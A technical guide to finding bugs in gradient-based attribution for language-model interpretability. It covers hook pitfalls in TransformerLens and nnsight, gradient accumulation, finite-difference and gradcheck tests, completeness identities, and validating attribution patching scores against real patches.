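Backward hooks in TransformerLens use PyTorch's module hooks. PyTorch passes them a tuple of gradients, which TransformerLens unpacks so that the user's function gets a plain tensor. If the function returns a gradient, it has to be converted back to a tuple. nkondapa's *Backward hooks and "modifying gradients"*, issue 1160 in the library's GitHub repository, describes a hook on GPT-2 small that returned its gradient unchanged. This should have had no effect, but the backward pass stopped with an error that the hook had changed the size of the value. Hooks that returned `None` worked.

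evcyen (2026), in *Fix backward hooks Runtime Error*, traced the cause to the missing conversion. PyTorch expects `None` or a tuple, and TransformerLens handed it the bare tensor. The gradient in the report had the shape [1, 3, 768]. Read as a tuple, it has one element of shape [3, 768], which probably explains the complaint about size. The fix, proposed on 18 February 2026, wraps a returned tensor in a one-element tuple and accepts a tuple as it is. Returning `(grad * 0.1,)` instead of `grad * 0.1` should therefore work with or without the fix. Since the bug stops the program, it can't have produced wrong scores unnoticed.

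Timing is a quieter risk. `run_with_hooks` runs only a forward pass and removes its hooks at the end, so TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* tells users to set `reset_hooks_end=False` when they add backward hooks. They then have to remove the hooks themselves. The guide's own example of scaling a gradient leaves the setting at its default. It is simpler to put both passes inside the library's context manager, which removes the hooks on exit:

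```
with model.hooks(bwd_hooks=[(name, save_grad)]):
    logits = model(tokens)
    metric = logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]
    metric.backward()
```

As a shortcut, `run_with_cache` also caches gradients when called with `incl_bwd=True`. This runs the backward pass from the model's own output, which has to be a single number such as the training loss, so a logit difference needs the longer version above.

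Hooks can also fail to attach because of a naming change in version 3.0, which TransformerLens (2026) released in April. Its new class for loading models uses different names for hook points, so `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, for example, is now `blocks.5.hook_out`. The old names work only in a compatibility mode. Outside that mode, a script that selects hook points with a function, such as one matching every name that ends in `hook_resid_post`, finds no match and attaches nothing. Checking that the cache isn't empty catches this.

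### Order rules in nnsight

In nnsight, code inside a `trace` block reads and changes activations as the model runs, so it has to access them in the order the model computes them. According to nnterp's guide, that order is attention output, MLP output, layer output, and then the next layer. Accessing layer 2 before layer 1 raises an error.

For gradients at two layers, the order is therefore activations, logits, backward block:

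```
with model.trace(prompt):
    h3 = model.layers_output[3]
    h7 = model.layers_output[7]
    logits = model.logits
    with (logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]).backward():
        g7 = h7.grad.save()
        g3 = h3.grad.save()
```

The backward pass reaches layer 7 before layer 3, so reading the gradients in that order is the safe choice.

As in plain PyTorch, a second backward pass in the same trace needs `retain_graph=True` on the first. The guide demonstrates this by backpropagating from the sum of the logits, s, and then from s², and checking that the two gradients differ. That check would pass even if the two passes had been added together. A stricter check is that the second gradient equals 2s times the first, since the derivative of s² is 2s times the derivative of s. If the passes have been added together, the factor is 2s + 1 instead.

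### State left over from earlier runs

A module hook stays on the model until the program removes it. TransformerLens' documentation calls this the main danger of PyTorch hooks, because a researcher who fixes a faulty hook and registers the new version still has the old one running. This happens easily in a notebook, where running a cell twice registers its hook twice. A hook that adds a steering vector then adds it twice, and a backward hook that multiplies the gradient by 0.1 multiplies it by 0.01. A duplicate ablation hook is not noticeable in the same run, because zeroing a head twice has the same effect as zeroing it once, but it still ablates the head in the next run, which the researcher believes is unmodified.

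In plain PyTorch, registering a hook returns a handle, and `handle.remove()` removes the hook. With gradient checkpointing, a patching hook has to stay until the backward pass ends. In TransformerLens, `remove_all_hook_fns()` clears everything except hooks marked as permanent, which need `including_permanent=True`. A few lines list the modules that still have hooks:

```
for name, m in model.named_modules():
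    if m._forward_hooks or m._forward_pre_hooks or m._backward_hooks:
        print(name)
```

Tensor hooks on activations disappear with the autograd graph, but hooks accumulate on a leaf tensor that a loop reuses, such as a zero tensor added to every run.

Gradients pile up too, and here an in-place operation inside PyTorch causes a particularly confusing error. `.backward()` adds each new gradient to a leaf tensor's `.grad` by overwriting it. A list that stores `.grad` after each pass therefore stores the same tensor several times. Suppose z is a leaf, and three metrics have gradients of 6, 2 and 1 with respect to it:

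```
grads = []
for run in runs:
    run(z).backward()
    grads.append(z.grad)
```

| Before each backward pass | Contents of `grads` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9, 9, 9 |
| `z.grad.zero_()`, from the second run on | 1, 1, 1 |
| `z.grad = None` | 6, 2, 1 |

The second row is the dangerous one because every prompt still gets the last prompt's value even though the programmer cleared the gradient. Setting `.grad` to `None` avoids this because PyTorch then creates a new tensor each time, and `torch.autograd.grad` avoids it by returning new tensors. `model.zero_grad()` doesn't help, since it clears only the gradients of the model's parameters.

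### Rules for hooks and edits

1. Clone an activation before editing it, and return the new tensor from the hook.
2. Clone whatever the cache keeps if any other code, including the model's own, may edit it in place.
3. Make edits with gradient recording on, and never through `.data`.
4. Register tensor hooks after the last edit and on the edited copy, unless the score is meant for the value before the edit.
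5. To change a gradient, return a new tensor and leave the hook's argument alone.
6. Remove hooks after the backward pass, in a `finally` block or a context manager, so that an error halfway through doesn't leave them on the model.
7. Use `torch.autograd.grad`, or set `.grad` to `None` before every backward pass.

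## How can the gradients be checked?

An attribution score can be wrong because the program returned the wrong gradient, or because the correct gradient poorly predicts the effect of a real patch. The gradient should be tested separately, before the scores are compared with the effects of real patches, because a mismatch in that comparison could come from either a bug or a strongly curved function.

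Comparing a small change to an activation with a full patch shows whether an error in attribution patching comes from a wrong gradient or from the linear approximation. If the activation moves a small fraction of the way towards its value from the other run, the change in the metric divided by that fraction should equal the attribution patching score. Moving it the whole way is activation patching. In the sigmoid example, where the patch goes from 8 to 0, a step of 1% in each direction gives −0.0027, the same as the gradient estimate, and the full patch gives −0.50. The gradient is therefore correct, and the error occurs because the sigmoid is flat near 8.

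### Finite differences

The finite-difference test estimates a slope from forward passes alone, so mistakes in the autograd graph can't affect it. It moves the activation a by a small step ε in a direction u, then in the opposite direction, and compares the result with the gradient g:

```
(M(a + εu) − M(a − εu)) / 2ε   should equal   g · u
```

For m = 3a³ at a = 2 with a step of 0.01, the two metric values are 24.361803 and 23.641797, so the estimate is 0.720006 / 0.02 = 36.0003. The true gradient is 36. The version with the detached branch returned 24. The test detects this error because `detach()` changes no values in the forward pass, so the estimate is unaffected. Stepping in only one direction would give a much less accurate estimate of 36.18.

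A layer output of GPT-2 small on the 14-token prompt has 10,752 numbers. Testing each one separately takes 21,504 forward passes, but changing them all at once along a random direction u takes two. A mistake in any part of the gradient g almost always changes g · u.

The computed gradient is a bad choice of direction to test. If a bug sets the gradient to zero at the first nine tokens, a step along that gradient doesn't move those tokens, so the test passes despite the bug.

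A check along one random direction can still miss a small error by chance. If the error is a tenth as long as the gradient, and the test allows a difference of 1% of the typical slope, one direction misses the error about 8% of the time. Three independent directions all miss it about once in 2,000 tries.

When the test fails, repeating it at each layer's output, starting from the last, can show which layer causes the failure. If a tensor is detached inside layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the test passes at the outputs of layers 9 to 11 and fails at the output of layer 8. The test is valid only if the perturbed runs use the same model code and patching hooks as the attribution script.

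### Step size and precision

A large step lets curvature distort the estimate. A small step makes the two metric values nearly equal, so rounding error dominates their difference. *Derivative Computation in PINNs* (2026), a paper on neural networks that solve differential equations, models the total error as

```
(ε² / 6) · |f'''|  +  κ · ε_m · |f| / ε
```

Here f''' is the third derivative, ε_m is the relative rounding error of the number format, and κ is a constant that depends on the implementation. The first term gives the 0.0003 in the example, since f''' = 18. The total is smallest when the step is proportional to the cube root of ε_m:

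| Format | ε_m | Cube root |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision (64 bits) | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000006 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.0078 | 0.2 |

These are starting points for numbers of size about 1. For a whole activation, it is practical to give u the same length, so that a step of 0.005 moves the activation by 0.5% of its length.

The bfloat16 row shows why the test shouldn't run in the format that most large models use. Numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart in bfloat16, so with a step of 0.01 the estimate for m = 24 can only be a multiple of 6.25. Random directions make this worse because they leave a very small change to measure. In 10,752 dimensions, the slope along a random unit vector is typically only about 1% of the gradient's length.

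If the right step is unclear, you can try several. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) describes a rule by Stepleman and Winarsky that keeps shrinking the step as long as successive estimates get closer together, and stops when they start to move apart.

Llama 3.1 8B would need 60 GiB for its weights in double precision. A version with two or three layers and random weights runs in double precision on most machines and is enough to find most coding mistakes. Llama's normalization code converts its input to 32 bits even in a double-precision model, so the check needs either a change to that line or a finite-difference step suited to single precision.

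### PyTorch's gradcheck

PyTorch has a built-in version of this test:

```
def f(a):
    return a ** 2 * (3 * a).detach()

a = torch.tensor(2., dtype=torch.float64, requires_grad=True)
torch.autograd.gradcheck(f, (a,))   # error: 36 against 24
```

According to PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026), `gradcheck` builds the whole Jacobian twice, column by column from finite differences and row by row from backward passes, and compares every entry. This is slow for activations because it takes the 21,504 forward passes mentioned above. With `fast_mode=True`, it compares a single number along random directions, as in the test described here. JAX's `check_grads` always uses one random direction, and by default it checks forward mode as well as the backward pass.

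PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck* uses a default step of 10⁻⁶, which is meant for double precision. In single precision, this step would restrict the estimate for m = 24 to multiples of about 0.95. In the forum thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a reply recommends converting both the tensors and the module to double, or raising the step to 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴. The user found that only 10⁻² worked, which is close to the step given by the cube-root rule.

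`gradcheck` can also fail on correct code:

- At exactly zero, PyTorch returns a slope of 0 for ReLU, but the central difference gives 0.5.
- If an input comes from `expand()`, several entries share one memory address, so changing one changes them all.
- Repeated backward passes must match exactly by default, and some GPU operations don't. The argument `nondet_tol` allows a small difference.

`gradgradcheck` tests second derivatives, which some corrections use, such as Zhang and Wang's. `torch.autograd.detect_anomaly()` raises an error when a backward step produces NaN and shows which forward operation is responsible. It slows the program, so PyTorch recommends it only for debugging.

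Methods that change the backward pass on purpose should fail a finite-difference test against the original model. For SiLU at −2, RelP's rule gives a slope of +0.119, while finite differences give −0.091. A test of the RelP code itself should save the values that RelP holds constant from an unperturbed run and reuse them in both perturbed runs. The finite difference then also gives +0.119, because the perturbed runs use the replacement model.

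### Identities that cost almost nothing

Some quantities must be equal regardless of what the model has learned. Checking each equality takes at most one more run of the scoring function. If the quantities differ, either the code has a mistake or the equality doesn't apply to this architecture.

**Logits with and without hooks.** The logits with all the reading hooks attached must match logits saved right after loading the model, before any hook exists, apart from any variation between identical runs. This check catches hooks that accidentally change activations and hooks left over from earlier experiments. Logits from a later run with the reading hooks removed are a weaker reference, because a forgotten hook would affect both runs.

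**Heads and their layer.** Nanda notes that linear scores add up within a layer, so at each position the head scores must sum to the score of the attention output. GPT-2 also adds a bias vector to that output, but it's the same in both runs, so it cancels in the difference. With a baseline of zero it doesn't cancel, and the sum is off by the bias times the gradient. If the check fails, the code has usually mixed up the head and position dimensions or read the two gradients from different versions of an edited tensor.

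The residual stream after layer 5 is the same tensor as the stream before layer 6, so the gradients at the two hook points must agree. If they don't, some hook between them has edited or detached the stream. The gradient at an attention output must also equal the gradient at the stream just after that output is added.

At the start of the backward pass, the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the final normalized stream must equal the output vector for "Mary" minus the output vector for "John" at the last position. It must be zero at every other position. This check catches a metric that reads the wrong position or has its sign reversed.

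Cached clean activations must match those from a fresh clean run. If they don't, an in-place edit may have overwritten the cache. At positions before the changed word, the clean and corrupted activations must match, so the attribution patching scores there must be zero.

Running the whole scoring function twice should give the same scores. If the second set is larger, the cause is probably gradients accumulating in `.grad` or a hook attached twice.

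These identities don't detect a tensor detached between an activation and the metric if both sides of the comparison depend on the same faulty gradient. Only the finite-difference test, or a method whose total is known in advance, detects this error reliably.

### When scores must add up

The scores can be checked against the total change in the metric if the method satisfies completeness, the property that the scores sum to that change. Only some methods do. Arora and colleagues point out that the versions of integrated gradients for internal activations need not satisfy the original method's axioms.

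| Method | What the scores must sum to |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on the embeddings | clean metric minus corrupted metric |
| Conductance or IG-activations, whole residual stream at one layer | clean metric minus corrupted metric |
| IG-activations, one layer's MLP outputs | the effect of patching that block alone |
| RelP with a zero baseline, in a model without bias terms | the metric itself |
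| Attribution patching, IG-inputs, AttnLRP, GIM | no fixed total |

If integrated gradients falls short of its total, increase the number of steps and see whether the gap closes. Take m = 3a³ again, with a going from 0 to 2, so that the scores should sum to 24. With midpoints, the correct code and the code with the detached branch give:

| Steps | Correct code | Detached branch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.76 | 15.84 |
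| 10 | 23.94 | 15.96 |
| 20 | 23.985 | 15.99 |

In the correct code, the gap shrinks to a quarter each time the number of steps doubles. With the detached branch, it approaches 8 instead of 0 as the number of steps grows. If the total is too large or too small by a factor of exactly n, the number of steps, the code averages the gradients the wrong number of times.

On real language models, the gap may not shrink smoothly as the number of steps increases. Makino and colleagues found texts on which thousands of steps weren't enough, so a persistent gap doesn't prove that the gradient is cut somewhere. A finite-difference test at one or two points on the path shows whether it is. Even if the scores add up to the correct total, individual scores may be wrong.

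### Comparing scores with real patches

Once the gradient is correct, the remaining check is whether it predicts real effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found almost no correlation between attribution patching and real patching in the robot model π0.5, but a correlation of 0.946 in another, GR00T N1.7.

It's hard to predict where the estimates will fail. Normalization was one of the main suspected causes of the poor results on the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from GPT-2 small by fine-tuning and compared the modified model with the original and a normally fine-tuned copy. Attribution patching on the stream was no more accurate without normalization, which suggests that other nonlinear parts of the model cause much of the error.

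The attribution patching scores for the whole residual stream can be checked without extra patching runs. Replacing the corrupted run's stream with the clean run's at every position in one layer reproduces the clean run's output, so the true effect is the difference between the metric's values on the two runs. The sum of the stream's scores at that layer should be close to this difference. A large gap shows strong curvature in the later layers, but the estimates for single heads may still be good.

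Testing individual components takes real patches. Patch each chosen component on the same prompts and in the same direction as the estimate, then compare the two sets of numbers in several ways:

- The correlation and the slope of the best-fitting line show whether the sizes are right.
- The rank correlation shows whether the order is right. In a further comparison on π0.5, the rank correlation rose about 2.5-fold while the ordinary correlation barely changed.
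- The signs need a separate look. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports attribution patching scores that were negatively correlated with measured effects in fully trained models, which a ranking by absolute value could hide.

### Choosing the sample

Patching only the top-scoring components reveals false positives, which score highly but have little real effect. It can't reveal false negatives, which are more serious because nobody follows them up. The sample therefore needs low-scoring components too.

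GPT-2 small has 2,016 components, counting each head at each position, on the 14-token prompt. Suppose a researcher patches the 20 with the highest scores and a random 100 of the remaining 1,996, and none of the 100 has a large effect. The researcher can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the 1,996 have large effects, but that could still be nearly 60 components. If only one of the 1,996 has a large effect, the random sample has a 5% chance of including it.

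Two changes make the check more likely to find errors. One is to sample more heavily where errors are likely, such as queries and keys, which made up many of the false negatives that Kramár and colleagues found. The other is to patch components in groups. Patching each head at all positions together takes 144 passes and covers every head at every position. A group with a much larger effect than expected from its scores is worth examining further. Components with opposite effects can still cancel within a group.

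### A bound on what AtP* missed

Kramár and colleagues turn group patching into a statistical test. It gives an upper limit on the effect of any component that AtP* didn't select:

1. Set aside the K components with the highest AtP* scores. Their plots use K = 1,024.
2. In each run, choose every remaining component with a small probability, 1% or 3% in their experiments. Patch all the chosen ones together and record the change in the metric.
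3. For each component, subtract the average change in the runs that left it alone from the average in the runs that patched it. The other components' effects roughly average out, so the difference estimates its own effect.
4. For a threshold θ, use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with unequal variances, to test whether the component's effect could be as large as θ. Keep the largest p-value among all the components.
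5. Find the smallest θ at which that p-value is still below the chosen level, for example 1%.

With 99% confidence, no unselected component then has an effect larger than θ. Suppose a component is in 30 of 1,000 runs, the changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the averages differ by 0.05. The standard error is 0.037 and the bound is about 0.14. With 4,000 runs and the same difference, the bound falls to about 0.09. On the two-names task, where the full change in the logit difference is about 7, either bound would rule out a major missed component.

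The test needs especially little compute when there are many prompt pairs, because each run can use a different pair. On Pythia-12B, it took far fewer passes per pair than checking the top 1,024 components individually.

The bound assumes that the effects of patched components roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact in pairs, the error in step 3 is proportional to the probability of choosing a component, which is a reason to keep that probability small. The t-test also assumes roughly normal data, and Kramár and colleagues suggest bootstrap resampling as a slower but safer alternative. Over many prompts, the bound applies to the average signed effect, so it can miss a component that raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half.

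### Which test finds which error

| Test | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, `gradcheck` | detached tensors, unrecorded edits, hooks removed before a checkpoint reruns | bad caches, a wrong metric, poor linear estimates |
| Logits with and without hooks | accidental edits, leftover hooks | anything that affects only the backward pass |
| Head scores against the layer score | mixed-up dimensions, gradients from different versions | a cut later in the model |
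| Gradients at two names | an edit or cut between the two | a fault after both |
| Cache against a fresh run | overwritten activations, dropout | wrong gradients |
| Scoring twice | accumulated gradients, duplicate hooks | errors that repeat exactly |
| Completeness | too few steps, cut graphs, wrong averaging | credit given to the wrong component |
| Real patches on a sample | saturation, curvature, wrong signs | rare components outside the sample |
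| AtP* bound | large effects outside the top K | effects that cancel across prompts |

In the routine below, `run(z)` adds z to the activation `a`, which has n numbers, and returns the metric. `attribute()` is the researcher's own scoring function.

```
reference = logits of the newly loaded model

# Hooks and state
assert logits with reading hooks ≈ reference
scores = attribute()
assert attribute() ≈ scores

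# True gradient (t = 0.005 in single precision)
z = zeros_like(a), requires_grad=True
g = autograd.grad(run(z), z)
repeat 3 times:
    u = random direction with the length of a
    slope = (run(t*u) − run(−t*u)) / (2*t)
    typical = norm(g) * norm(u) / sqrt(n)
    assert |slope − sum(g*u)| < 0.01 * typical

# Identities
assert sum of head scores ≈ layer score
assert gradient after layer 5 ≈ gradient before layer 6
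if the method is complete:
    assert sum(scores) ≈ known total

# Real patches
sample = 20 highest |scores| + 100 random others
effects = real patch of each component in sample
print correlation, rank correlation, slope
print largest effect among the random 100
```

For attribution patching, the checks before the real patches take about 16 passes in total, so they can run after every change to the code. Single precision may need a looser tolerance than 1%. The real patches need repeating for each new model, task or type of component.
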